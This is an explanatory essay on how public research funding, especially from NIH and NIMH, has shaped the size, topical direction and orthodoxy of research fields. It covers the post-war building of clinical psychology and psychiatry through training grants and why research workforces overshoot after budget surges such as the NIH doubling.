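# How public research funding shapes the size, direction and orthodoxy of a research field

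## How public money reaches a research field

Governments pay for most of the world's basic research, meaning research with no immediate application. They do so, the economist Kyle Myers explains, because a firm can rarely capture the full value of a scientific discovery and so has little reason to pay for one. The money also pays to train students and create jobs for them. Over decades, it can build a research field, a group of people who work on related questions and share methods, journals and a job market. The central question is whether a government can create a lasting field without narrowing the questions its members ask.

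Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. NIH consists of 27 institutes and centres, most of which specialise in a disease, an organ or another area of health. Its records are detailed enough to trace funding from Congress to a researcher's salary.

### From appropriation to salary

Public research money begins as an appropriation, which is money that a legislature assigns to an agency for a set period, usually a year. In the United States, the president proposes a figure and Congress decides. For the 2026 fiscal year, the White House asked for $27.9 billion for NIH, a cut of about 41%, and Congress provided $47.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). Congress divides the money among the accounts of the separate institutes.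 It sometimes names an amount for a subject such as Alzheimer's disease, but it has not usually directed money to particular diseases or projects. The division among accounts still does much to determine which topics get funded, since money for the cancer institute mostly pays for work on cancer.

In 2023 NIH spent nearly 82% of its budget on outside researchers, about 11% on its own laboratories and the remaining 6% on administration and buildings. Each institute's director and staff divide its money between programmes. Officials called programme officers oversee particular subjects and publish announcements inviting applications. A researcher whose proposal succeeds becomes the principal investigator, who holds the grant and runs the group it pays for.

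NIH's *The Peer Review Process* describes two reviews of the proposal, first for scientific merit and then for relevance to the institute's mission. A panel called a study section does the initial scoring. Its members are mostly scientists from the applicant's own field who work outside government. NIH averages their scores and usually converts the average to a percentile. The institute's advisory council, made up of outside scientists and some members of the public, then recommends proposals for funding. The institute's director makes the final decision (NIH, 2022).

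For most of NIH's history, a few dozen scientists in a field, sitting on review panels, largely determined which of their colleagues got money, despite the formal order of authority. Sampat (2023), in *The history and political economy of NIH peer review*, reports that the institutes tended to follow the panels' percentile rankings very closely. About half of them used a payline, a percentile cut-off that served as the main basis for funding a proposal. In November 2025, NIH began moving its institutes away from paylines and told them to weigh scores together with agency priorities, strategic plans and budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). The change gives more influence to directors and to whoever sets the priorities.

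NIH pays each award to a university or hospital, and part of it covers indirect costs, which are the buildings and administration that the institution's projects share. Indirect costs made up 28% of the $33 billion that NIH awarded in 2024. Since 82% of NIH's appropriation goes to outside researchers, roughly 59 cents of each appropriated dollar pay directly for outside projects and 23 cents pay for their indirect costs.

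The timing of payment can also reduce the number of laboratories that win money in a given year, even without a cut in the appropriation. NIH has usually approved projects for four or five years but released the money one year at a time, with no legal obligation to continue. In 2025 it began paying for more projects in full at the start. The success rate (the share of applications that win funding) fell from 19% to 13%, although the total budget hardly changed. A 13% rise in applications may explain part of the fall, but the larger up-front payments also left less money for new projects.

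At the end of the chain, universities choose whom to employ, often without money of their own to pay them. In Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, Mike Lauer, who ran NIH's external grants from 2015 until 2025, explains that universities hire scientists on "soft money", meaning the scientists must win grants to cover some or all of their own salaries. Each grant also pays the university overheads on top of the salary, and the same holds for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. This gives universities a reason to hire more people than their own income could support. NIH money now supports more than 300,000 people at over 2,500 institutions. A scientist on soft money who loses a grant may also lose the laboratory and the job, and so has a motive to propose what the next panel is likely to approve.

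### The instruments

An agency can spend its appropriation in several ways, which differ mainly in who picks the topic.

| Instrument | Who chooses the topic | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Training grant | The agency names the field; the university selects the trainees | Students' and postdoctoral researchers' time while they learn |
| Investigator-initiated grant | The researcher | A project, including salaries |
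| Targeted call | The agency; researchers propose how to tackle the topic | A project on the named topic |
| Contract | The agency, which also controls the goals and direction of the work | A specified piece of research |
| Agency's own laboratories | The agency's leaders and its staff scientists | Salaried government researchers and their equipment |

Investigator-initiated grants make up more than 80% of NIH's external funding, according to *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* by Elizabeth Ginexi, who spent 22 years at NIH as a programme officer. Research grants also pay students and postdoctoral researchers, so an agency may be training a workforce with money that isn't labelled as training. Lauer's figures for 2024, about $1 billion for fellowships and training grants and some $30 billion for research grants, therefore understate the support for training.

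Targeted calls have become more common. NIH calls them requests for applications (RFAs) when they come with reserved money, and a typical one in the set Myers studied reserves $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as paediatric brain tumours. According to Ginexi, programme officers looked for neglected problems by reading, attending conferences and examining the institute's existing grants. They then wrote up a concept and defended it before the advisory council, which voted in a public meeting. The institute published the call, with its scope, budget and review criteria, only if the council approved. A specially convened panel could then score the applications against one another. This can help an unfashionable subject, because a proposal on a rare disease competes with other proposals on rare diseases, before reviewers who know the area, instead of with cancer proposals before a general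 panel. Ginexi, a sharp critic of the current administration, adds that since 2025 the health department must approve a concept before the council sees it.

Contracts and government laboratories give an agency the most control, but they are less likely to establish a field across many universities. NIH's own laboratories employ nearly 6,000 physicians and scientists, most of them on one campus in Maryland.

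### How the American system arose

Before the Second World War, the US government paid for little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. Private foundations provided more. In 1934 the Rockefeller Foundation alone provided two-thirds of the country's medical research funding, according to a figure Ginexi cites. The foundation had begun to replace large grants to institutions with project grants of three to five years, partly to steer research towards its own priorities. Alan Gregg, who headed its medical programme, disliked the change and feared that small grants would make researchers timid and short-sighted.

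The Second World War brought the US government into research funding. In 1941 President Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, which included a Committee on Medical Research. This committee bought research by contract because it needed answers to specific problems, such as malaria and the mass production of penicillin. Panels of outside experts graded each proposal for scientific feasibility, and the committee then judged its likely value to the war. Of the 951 proposals Sampat counts, the panels recommended 638, and 593 became contracts. NIH's two levels of review descend from this procedure. Lauer instead traces the small project grant to the Rockefeller Foundation, arguing that universities had grown used to it, but the historians Sampat draws on find that the foundation had only a limited direct influence.

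Roosevelt asked Bush how the country could continue its wartime research effort in peacetime. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) answered that progress in health, industry and defence depends on basic research, that important discoveries often come from unexpected directions, and that government should therefore pay for research without directing it. He proposed a single new agency with stable funds, which would leave the "method and scope of research" to the universities and answer to the president and Congress for its programme. He wanted no more than $5 million for medical research in the first year, rising to perhaps $20 million.

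Bush considered training scientists as important as funding projects. He called the number of trained scientists "the real ceiling" on new knowledge and estimated that, because of the war, the country would have about 17,000 fewer advanced degrees in science and engineering by 1955. One of his advisory committees designed a program of 24,000 undergraduate scholarships and 900 graduate fellowships, at about $30 million a year. The same committee warned that too much scholarship money could draw a disproportionate share of the nation's talent into science, which would harm both science and the nation. The founding document of American science policy thus contained both the idea that a government can increase the number of researchers by paying for their training and the concern that it could train too many.

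Senator Harley Kilgore, a New Deal Democrat, had a rival plan for a foundation that would include laypeople on its board and fund research aimed at public needs. While the two camps argued, NIH officials took over 66 of the wartime medical contracts in January 1946, which tripled their agency's budget. They wrote to medical school deans to ask who needed money, and within a year NIH had made 264 grants at 77 universities. When Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, it was too late for the new foundation to become the main funder of medical research.

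NIH's budget rose about sixteenfold in real terms between 1945 and 1955 and roughly tenfold again by 1968. Its review panels, called study sections, grew from 21 handling about 800 applications a year to more than 250 handling nearly 60,000. The resulting system satisfied neither Bush nor Kilgore entirely. Congress funded institutes named after diseases, as Kilgore's supporters might have wished, but panels of scientists chose most of the projects, much as Bush's supporters would have wished.

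### Size, direction and orthodoxy

Public money can change a field's size, its direction and its orthodoxy. These can move separately, and each needs its own measure.

A field's size can mean the number of people in it, the doctorates it awards each year, or the papers it publishes. These measures often give different results. The number of papers may rise because each researcher writes more of them. The number of doctorates reflects new entrants but responds slowly, since by Bush's estimate a student needs at least six years after entering college to earn one. The number of people depends on who is counted. NIH's figure of 300,000 includes everyone who performs the research it supports, a much larger group than the principal investigators. To judge whether a field lasts, one must count again after the original grants have ended.

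Direction is the distribution of a field's work across topics. To measure it, an analyst sorts grants or papers into topics and calculates the share of each. If *p*ᵢ is the share of topic *i*, the sum of the squared shares, Σ*p*ᵢ², is a simple index of concentration. Four topics with a quarter of the papers each give an index of 0.25. If one of them grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the index rises to 0.52. The index does not detect a change of subject that leaves concentration the same, such as when the dominant topic is replaced by another with the same 70% share. Relabelling can also distort the measurement, because researchers who describe existing work in a funder's preferred words will appear to have changed topic.

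Orthodoxy is a set of questions, methods and assumptions that researchers must accept if they are to win funding, publish or find a post easily. Ideally, one would measure its strength by comparing the funding success rates of equally good proposals that accept or reject the field's usual assumptions. If 20% of the conforming proposals and 10% of the dissenting ones were funded, dissent would halve a researcher's chances. This comparison is difficult because rejected proposals are mostly confidential, and the usual evidence of a proposal's quality is the score from the panel whose fairness is in doubt. It may also miss researchers who don't apply because they expect to be refused.

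A field can be concentrated without being orthodox. Researchers may crowd onto one topic because a new technique has made it practical to study, and a dissenter with a good idea might still get funding. A field can also cover dozens of topics and still be orthodox, if every funded project rests on the same assumption about what causes the phenomenon under study.

### Cause and effect

Funding can make a field grow, but it also follows fields that are already growing, so a larger budget does not always explain a larger membership. The response to NIH's letter of 1946 was so large that the agency went back to Congress for more money, and by the 1950s the universities that depended on its grants were lobbying for larger ones. Two wealthy advocates for patients, Mary Lasker and Florence Mahoney, cultivated the legislators who controlled the health budget and helped create several institutes.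 Lauer observes that institutes backed by a patients' group are much larger than the rest, and that the cancer institute receives about a fifth of NIH's budget. A discovery such as penicillin can also attract researchers and appropriations at the same time.

Some of a field's apparent growth may also come from existing researchers changing funders. Bush conceded that federal money would probably displace some funding from foundations and private donors. The number of federally funded researchers would then rise partly because some had moved from private to federal salaries.

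Comparing individual scientists raises a similar difficulty. Panels try to pick the strongest applicants, so winners might have published more than losers even without the grant, and raw publication counts cannot separate that gap from the grant's effect. Myers avoided this problem by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated constraints on NIH's budget. Differences between institutes suggest how this can happen. Before 2025, by Lauer's account, an applicant to the cancer institute had perhaps a 10–12% chance of funding, compared with 30% at the institute for basic biomedical science, so a good but not outstanding proposal could fail at the first and succeed at the second. The retreat from paylines will probably make later comparisons of this kind harder, because directors who weigh priorities case by case leave no sharp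 cutoff between proposals of nearly equal quality.

Even a clean comparison of grant applicants can show only how one more grant affects one more scientist within an existing funding system. The central question is whether the field would have existed without that system, and the best evidence comes from historical cases in which a government began to pay at a known date for work that few people were doing. American mental health research is one such case. In 1945 Bush counted about seven million mentally ill Americans, who filled more than a third of the country's hospital beds, and a year later Congress created the National Institute of Mental Health.

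## How training grants built clinical psychology and psychiatry

Psychiatrists are physicians who specialise in mental illness. Clinical psychologists treat many of the same patients but have a doctorate in psychology instead of a medical degree. At the start of the Second World War, the United States had about 3,500 psychiatrists, and its clinical psychologists mostly gave mental tests. By 1984 it had about 34,000 psychiatrists and about 34,000 psychologists who provided health care, according to estimates in *Effectiveness Of Mental Health Clinical Training Programs Cannot Be Evaluated* (1984), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examined federal spending for Congress.

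Federal money paid for much of the training behind this growth. The government later withdrew most of that money, so the case is a fair test of whether public funding can create a lasting profession. It is a weaker test of whether such funding can create a research field, because the programme mainly trained people to treat patients.

### Psychiatry before federal money

The Rockefeller Foundation had been building up university psychiatry since the early 1930s, when many North American universities had a poor psychiatry department or none. Alan Gregg, the foundation officer, feared that small project grants made researchers timid and wanted to give selected institutions large, long-term support. He lost the wider argument with his trustees but won a compromise that let him concentrate on psychiatry and related sciences, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Director of Medical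 Sciences, 1930-1945*.

The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Building Understanding of Mental Health* reports that the Rockefeller Foundation spent $11.5 million on the field in ten years. The foundation set up a psychiatry department at the University of Chicago and strengthened those at Johns Hopkins, Colorado and Michigan, among others. The money paid for buildings, endowments, research and fellowships. By 1943, psychiatry and related subjects accounted for three-quarters of the medical division's budget.

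Some of these departments lasted long after their grants ended. The foundation supported a new, independent department of neuropsychiatry at Washington University in St Louis for six years from 1938. The department still exists as WashU Psychiatry.

The Archive Center considers the foundation largely responsible for the development of American psychiatry. Morison (1964), in *Some Illnesses of Mental Health*, was more cautious, although he had worked in philanthropy for twenty years and admired Gregg. He wrote that so much else happened in the same period that it was hard to tie particular results to the grants. He judged that the effort to establish psychiatry as an academic subject had succeeded almost spectacularly, and that by 1964 nearly every American medical school gave it a large place in the curriculum. He was less sure that psychiatrists had learned to do productive research.

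### Wartime casualties and the 1946 Act

The war created the political case for a much larger effort. By August 1945 the armed forces had rejected 1.8 million men on psychiatric or neurological grounds, more than for any other reason, according to *Mind, Brain, Body, and Behavior* (Farreras, Hannaway and Harden, 2004). The same grounds accounted for 40% of discharges among the men the forces had accepted. In April 1946 patients with these conditions filled 44,000 of the 74,000 hospital beds run by the Veterans Administration (VA), the federal agency that cares for former service members.

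The rejections were an unreliable measure of illness. According to *Mobilizing for the Mind* (2024), military examiners could not classify recruits accurately, and Generals Marshall and Eisenhower took the heavy reliance on screening as a sign that psychiatry was of little use. Still, the number of rejections impressed Congress and suggested a shortage of people who could treat the casualties.

Robert Felix, a psychiatrist who ran the small Division of Mental Hygiene in the US Public Health Service, drafted a bill in response. His predecessor had wanted a research institute modelled on the National Cancer Institute, and Felix added training and community services to this plan. Representative Percy Priest introduced the bill in March 1945. Of the 47 witnesses who testified in person, 21 were veterans. Critics feared socialised medicine, the cost, and federal interference in state welfare programmes.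 The superintendent of St Elizabeths, a federal mental hospital in Washington, wanted the money to go to existing institutions such as his own.

President Truman signed the National Mental Health Act on 3 July 1946. It authorised research, training grants, aid to the states and a National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), but Congress gave Felix no money to run the institute. He paid for the first two meetings of its advisory council with $15,000 from the Greentree Foundation, a small private organisation in New York. Training grants began in the 1948 fiscal year, and NIMH formally opened in April 1949.

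Officials in the Public Health Service then tried to split the new institute's work among several agencies, with research going to NIH and much of the training elsewhere. Felix persuaded NIH's director to take the whole programme by giving up control of two federal hospitals for drug addicts. This kept research and training for practice under one director, who could present them to Congress as a single answer to mental illness.

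### Students, departments and jobs

The VA needed staff before the new institute could train them. In 1945 the VA asked the American Psychological Association (APA) for a list of universities whose doctoral graduates would make acceptable clinical psychologists, according to Routh's *Education and Training*. *Training in the Veterans Administration* (Peck and Ash, 1964) records that the VA brought clinical psychology into its hospitals the next year.

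By the late 1940s federal money could support a psychologist at every stage of training. The GI Bill paid for veterans' education, including graduate study, and caused a surge of interest in psychology programmes. The Public Health Service gave university departments grants for clinical training, and the Veterans Administration arranged practical work and internships in its hospitals. *The Affirmation of the Scientist-Practitioner*, a history of the period, traces these measures to the government's wish not to fail veterans as it had after the First World War.

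Each payment removed a different obstacle. Stipends let students spend four years on a doctorate, but departments also needed people to teach clinical work, and grants could pay for them. Universities had little reason to keep these teachers if their students could not find jobs, a risk that the VA's demand for staff reduced. The VA also gave universities access to hospitals for training students, which few psychology departments could have provided themselves.

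Psychiatry started from a stronger position. Its trainees were already physicians, and they learned the specialty as residents, training while they worked in a hospital. The number of residency posts across American medicine doubled by 1947, as VA hospitals partnered with medical schools.

### Accreditation and the Boulder model

The VA's request for a list required someone to decide what a clinical psychologist should know. In March 1947 the APA's board authorised a committee to recommend a curriculum, set standards, and visit and report on each university that taught clinical psychology. This began accreditation, the formal approval of training programmes by an outside body, and federal money helped the APA develop it.

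The committee published its curriculum the same year in *Recommended Graduate Training Program in Clinical Psychology* (Hilgard, Kelly and colleagues, 1947), which proposed a doctorate of at least four years, including an internship. Every student would study general psychology, the psychodynamics of behaviour (roughly, the motives and emotional conflicts behind it), diagnostic methods, therapy, research methods and related disciplines. The committee wanted to prevent universities from turning out technicians who could, for example, interpret the Rorschach inkblot test but do little else.

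Its members worried about the influence of the money. They complained of a "breathless preoccupation with actual training", which they attributed largely to the VA and Public Health Service programmes, and insisted that the VA's financial arrangements should not determine the curriculum. They declined to publish a detailed syllabus because it might settle the field too early, and they wanted students to meet teachers with a variety of views.

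In other respects the committee narrowed the field. It supported an end to training clinical psychologists at master's level, which closed a shorter route into the profession. It also made psychodynamics compulsory at a time when psychoanalytic ideas were prevalent among leading American psychiatrists. A university that taught something else instead risked losing the APA's approval and, with it, its students' access to VA posts. By asking the APA for a list of acceptable programmes, the government had given the association much more power to set a common standard, without itself telling psychologists what to believe.

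In 1949 federal money also paid for a conference at the University of Colorado in Boulder, where leaders of the field endorsed what became known as the scientist-practitioner model. Under this model a clinical psychologist earns a PhD by doing original research and learns to diagnose and treat patients. This compromise let academic psychologists, who had accepted professional training reluctantly, keep it inside research departments, while giving the government the practitioners it wanted.

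### How the training budget grew

NIMH's spending on training rose about twentyfold, from $1.4 million in 1948 to $28.9 million in 1960. In each of those years, the institute spent more on training than on research grants to outside scientists.

| Fiscal year | Training ($ million) | External research grants ($ million) | Total NIMH appropriation ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
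| 1950 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 11.3 |
| 1951 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| 1954 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 11.7 |
| 1957 | 12.3 | 8.1 | 30.0 |
| 1960 | 28.9 | 24.9 | 67.5 |

The figures come from the NIMH records that Farreras and colleagues reproduce. Growth was uneven, and training money halved between 1950 and 1951, but NIMH still spent $16.8 million on training in its first six budget years. By 1960 it had spent a total of about $108 million. Morison puts the Rockefeller Foundation's spending on psychiatry and related disciplines at a little over $16 million in twenty years, nearly two-thirds of which went to neurology, psychology and other neighbouring fields. The foundation had shown that grants could establish departments, but it never had enough money to staff a national profession.

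The relative size of each mental health profession depended partly on a political bargain. NIMH paid to train psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and psychiatric nurses. In a 1975 interview, Felix recalled that psychologists wrote some of the best applications, and that in one year they would have received 60–70% of the money if NIMH had funded them in order of merit. Psychiatrists protested that they were the captains of the team. The advisory council, where psychiatrists had more allies, resolved to give psychiatry 40% and each of the other professions 20%. Felix said he was ashamed of the rule. Students in the other professions also never received stipends more than two-thirds as large as those for psychiatry students.

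Felix remembered the formula lasting several years, but its effect may have lasted decades. In fiscal years 1980–83, psychiatry received 44% of the clinical training money that NIMH divided among the four professions. Social work received 21%, psychology 19% and nursing 16%.

### The cuts and the 1984 audit

Clinical training also lost most of its funding in those years. Awards fell from $72.1 million in 1980 to $20.7 million in 1983, less than the $23.1 million recorded for 1960 even before adjusting for inflation. The Reagan administration had proposed ending the programme in 1983, but Congress kept it.

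| Fiscal year | Psychiatry ($ million) | Social work ($ million) | Psychology ($ million) | Psychiatric nursing ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 22.5 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| 1981 | 20.3 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| 1982 | 12.9 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 1983 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Four-year total | 61.1 | 29.5 | 26.3 | 22.3 |

The four totals add up to $139.2 million (the annual figures for social work come to slightly more than its total, presumably because of rounding). NIMH awarded $197.5 million in all, and the rest went to less qualified mental health workers, state workforce planning and special programmes, including one for students from ethnic minorities.

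Senator Daniel Inouye had asked GAO how NIMH divided the money and whether it met the needs Congress had named, such as care for children and the elderly. GAO concluded that no one could tell, because NIMH did not routinely find out where its trainees worked and had no actual count of most of them. For one type of psychiatry grant, officials assumed that each award benefited 86 people, the size of a typical medical school class. They multiplied that by 64 grants and reported that 5,504 physicians had benefited, at an average cost of $510. For another type, they counted nearly 52,000 medical students at $104 each, though most of those students would never have become psychiatrists.

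NIMH blamed the gaps in its data on cuts to its staff and budget, but the gaps predated the cuts. Officials told the auditors they had not needed such data before 1980 because no one had identified priorities for the programme until then. The institute had hired the American Psychiatric Association in 1977 to count the country's psychiatrists, but the association never issued a final report because some of its survey data were wrong. After more than thirty years of grants, NIMH could not compare the careers of people it had supported with those of similar people it had not. The tenfold growth in psychiatrists since the war is consistent with the grants having had a large effect, but it doesn't show how many would have entered the profession without them.

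### What sustained the professions

Neither profession shrank when training grants declined. By the late 1990s, there were an estimated 39,000 psychiatrists and 78,000 clinical psychologists. The number of clinical psychologists had apparently doubled since 1984, although this is only a rough figure because surveys define the profession differently. Even so, that growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that the profession depended on NIMH stipends.

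By 1981, few psychiatric residents depended on NIMH stipends. GAO's figures show 64 stipends for the country's 4,545 psychiatric residents that year. Stipends and related costs accounted for only 11% of the psychiatry training grants that GAO analysed for 1980–82, and the rest went largely to teaching staff and courses. A cut could therefore weaken a psychiatry department without removing many of its residents, whom hospitals employed. Psychology students were more exposed to cuts, because stipends and related costs accounted for about 77% of the grants in their field.

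Most graduates earned their living from patients. Perhaps a third to a half of American psychiatrists were in private practice as early as 1930, well before the federal programme. Psychologists had to fight harder for fees because physicians had long claimed psychotherapy as their own. From the 1970s a group of private practitioners won control of state psychological associations and then of the APA, and used that position to secure payment from health insurers. About 45% of clinical psychologists now work in private practice and 17% in hospitals.

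New independent professional schools of psychology, many of them run for profit, could use tuition fees to expand without waiting for a federal grant. The APA now accredits 108 programmes for the Doctor of Psychology degree (PsyD), which requires no research dissertation, and 256 PhD programmes in clinical psychology.

But the federal government continued to support training through the VA, which remains the largest single employer and trainer of clinical psychologists, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *PCSAS Accreditation Is Recognized by Veterans Health Administration*. One in five doctoral interns in psychology trains there, according to an APA figure quoted in *The VA Trains the Majority of American Healthcare Professionals*, a fact sheet from the Veterans Healthcare Policy Institute, which campaigns for veterans' health care. The professions survived the loss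 of one federal programme partly because the VA continued to hire and train their members.

Training money had less influence on where people worked. In 1964 Morison observed that the number of psychiatrists in mental hospitals had risen only slowly since 1930, while Harvard College had gone from less than one full-time psychiatrist to seven. He thought academic psychiatry had become preoccupied with the problems of fairly healthy people and had left the severely ill to others. NIMH later found that many psychiatrists were leaving state hospitals for private work.

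Congress tried to correct this in 1980 by requiring students to give a year of service for each year of support, and NIMH directed that service to places and groups that lacked care. Anyone who refused had to repay three times the support, with interest. One employee with part-time help kept the records by hand, and by mid-1983 only about 300 of some 2,000 new student appointments had reached the monitoring system. Few students had yet begun their service, so GAO could not judge whether the rule worked.

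### Practitioners and researchers

The same programme did much less, at least directly, to produce researchers. NIMH recorded 80% of its training money as clinical training and 20% as research training in every year from 1948 to 1960. Such a constant ratio is probably an estimate from a fixed formula, so it does not measure how many trainees went into research, but it suggests that the institute saw its main job as supplying practitioners.

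In psychiatry, research lagged behind teaching from the beginning. The Rockefeller Foundation spent heavily on research, but Morison reports that virtually all of it was in related sciences such as physiology and genetics. Within psychiatry, the money mainly built teaching departments. Morison added that most of the big advances in treating the severely ill came from European clinics and American state hospitals, not medical school departments. Felix said of the institute's early years that clinical research in psychiatry "wasn't even research", because psychiatrists listened to people talk, drew hypotheses and called them facts.

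In its first five years, the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) spent over $5 million in research grants on 165 projects. Medical schools, which did most of the country's health research, received only 11% of the money, while colleges and universities received 52%. Psychologists in university departments had more experience than psychiatrists of running experiments and, according to Robert Felix, NIMH's first director, of writing grant applications. Over time, NIMH changed which causes and treatments of mental illness it funded research on.

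Clinical psychology was supposed to avoid this separation, because every graduate of a Boulder programme had done original research. The 1947 committee knew that some people thought scientific and therapeutic attitudes mixed poorly in one person, but it refused to accept this without proof. Later careers partly support the sceptics. Only about 11% of clinical psychologists now work in universities. Some of the others do research in hospitals and elsewhere, but for most the PhD has been a qualification for practice.

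Practitioners eventually objected to the research requirement, arguing that APA-approved programmes neglected the skills their graduates would use. A conference at Vail, Colorado, in 1973 led the APA to accept programmes designed mainly for practice. Many academic psychologists complained instead that therapists were using untested treatments. In 1994 research-minded programmes formed the Academy of Psychological Clinical Science, and in 2007 its members voted for a separate system, the Psychological Clinical Science Accreditation System (PCSAS). To be accredited, a programme must show that at least half of its graduates work as clinical scientists. PCSAS has accredited 46 programmes in the United States and Canada.

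The Boulder standard lost its monopoly, although the APA took more than twenty years to approve an alternative. Federal employment still affected which standards mattered. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the VA has since agreed to accept students and graduates of PCSAS programmes for internships and jobs, the same posts that had made the APA's approval so valuable in the 1940s.

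## Why research workforces overshoot when budgets surge and stall

Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists kept their livelihoods when federal training money fell, because patients and insurers paid them. Academic researchers depend more on the government because they usually need both a university post and a grant, and public budgets affect the supply of each. A budget that grows quickly and then levels off can leave a field with many more trained people than it can support, even if the budget is never cut. This happened in American biomedical research after 2003.

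### How many successors a professor trains

Professors train the people who will compete to replace them. Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, measured this with R0, the basic reproduction number. Epidemiologists use R0 for the average number of people one infected person infects when almost everyone is susceptible. In academia, it is the number of new doctorates one professor trains in a career:

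R0 = (doctorates awarded per year ÷ number of professors) × length of a professor's career in years

The science blogger Neuroskeptic uses the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as an example in *Does Science Produce Too Many PhD Graduates?*. MIT awards about 500 doctorates a year and has about 1,000 professors, who stay for 20 years on average, so its R0, the number of doctoral graduates per professor over that time, is 10.

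If a field stays the same size, each professor leaves one vacancy, so the share of graduates who can become professors is 1/R0, where R0 is the number of doctoral graduates a professor trains over a career. For US engineering as a whole, R0 was 7.8, which gives 12.8%. *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences* (Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues, 2015) reports about one tenure-track post (one that can become permanent) for every 6.3 doctorates in biomedicine, or about 16%. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) repeats the engineering calculation for 2006–2021 and reports an average R0 of 8.1, or 12.4%. The share fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014 and has hardly changed since.

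The odds of becoming a professor improve while a field is growing. Suppose a field has 1,000 professors and an R0 of 7.8. Each year it awards 390 doctorates and 50 professors retire. If universities also create 30 new posts a year, 80 of the 390 graduates, or about 21%, can become professors. When the growth stops, the share drops back to 13%. Since a doctorate takes about six years, many students who enrolled during the growth will graduate after it has stopped.

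Neuroskeptic objects that R0 is weak evidence of a surplus if most graduates never wanted to be professors, and that nobody can say what a healthy R0 would be without knowing how many graduates opt out. Roy and colleagues cite a survey of 3,253 graduate students in which fewer than half wanted a long-term academic career. If exactly half of engineering graduates wanted a professorship, their chances of getting one would double to about 25%, which is still poor. Some students may also have given up on academic careers because they had seen how poor their chances were.

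Nobody sets the number of trainees to match the number of posts. The National Institute of Mental Health built clinical psychology with training grants, so officials at least decided how many students to support. In biomedicine, most of the later growth came through research grants. According to *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs*, NIH research grants supported 8,000 graduate students in 1979 and 25,500 in 2009, while the number on NIH training grants rose only from 4,500 to 5,800. A principal investigator hires students because the project needs their labour now, whether or not the field will have posts for them in ten years.

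### Why a flat budget can mean fewer new grants

A grant that lasts several years commits money from future budgets. Suppose an agency has a budget of 100 units a year, and every grant lasts four years and costs one unit a year. The agency supports 100 grants at a time, and each year 25 end and 25 begin. The legislature raises the budget by 15% a year for five years, then holds it flat.

| Year | Budget | Owed to existing grants | New grants |
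|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Growth, year 1 | 115 | 75 | 40 |
| Growth, year 2 | 132 | 90 | 42 |
| Growth, year 3 | 152 | 107 | 45 |
| Growth, year 4 | 175 | 127 | 48 |
| Growth, year 5 | 201 | 135 | 66 |
| Flat, year 1 | 201 | 159 | 42 |
| Flat, year 2 | 201 | 156 | 45 |
| Flat, year 3 | 201 | 153 | 48 |
| Flat, year 4 | 201 | 135 | 66 |

Each year, the agency can replace the grants that have just expired and add as many as the growth in its budget will fund. In the last year of the surge, 40 grants expire and the budget grows by enough to fund 26 more, so the agency can start 66. A year later, 42 expire and the budget stays flat, so the agency can start only 42. That is a drop of 36%, even though the budget is still twice its original size. If 265 researchers applied in each of those two years, the success rate would fall from 25% to 16%. The number of new grants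 then repeats a four-year cycle of 42, 45, 48 and 66, so a researcher's chances depend partly on the year they apply.

Real agencies can reduce the fall by trimming existing grants or varying their length. Inflation makes it worse, since a flat budget funds fewer grants each year.

The number of people entering a field swings in a similar way. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, explain this with the accelerator model, which economists use to show why business investment rises and falls more sharply than consumption. If *K*ₜ is the number of working scientists in year *t*, *I*ₜ the number of newcomers and δ the share who leave each year, then

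*K*ₜ = *I*ₜ + (1 − δ)*K*ₜ₋₁

A field of 1,000 scientists in which 5% leave each year needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 in five years, it must add 100 people a year on top of replacing those who leave, so it needs 150 newcomers in the first year and 170 in the fifth. Once it reaches 1,500 and stops growing, it needs only 75 a year, fewer than half as many as the year before. Universities that expanded to train 170 people a year will find it hard to shrink so fast.

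A slower expansion reduces the swing. If the same field took 20 years to reach 1,500, its intake would peak at about 99 a year and then settle at 75. Freeman and Van Reenen add that the costs of expansion, such as disruption and hiring, probably rise more than proportionally with its speed, so that building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. If the cost rises with the square of each year's growth, the 20-year expansion costs a quarter as much as the five-year one. But a slower expansion leaves the field with fewer scientists in the meantime, which matters if the problem is urgent. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter version of their argument in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that a sharp increase is sometimes the better choice.

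### The doubling of the NIH budget

NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen put the real increase at 66%, using a price index for biomedical research. Growth then fell to 3% in 2004 and to zero by 2007. By then, rising costs had cut the budget's purchasing power by about 11%.

Universities spent their own money on new laboratories because they expected their scientists to win the NIH grants to run them, according to *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations* (Gomez Diaz, 2012), a master's thesis that draws partly on press reports from the period. They could have foreseen when growth of 15% a year would end, because the Senate had voted 98–0 in 1997 to double NIH's budget in five years. In 1998 a National Research Council committee had also urged restraint in the growth of life-science doctorates. But few people expected the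 stall to be so severe. Elias Zerhouni, then NIH's director, said that even in the worst scenario people had not thought the budget would fall behind inflation.

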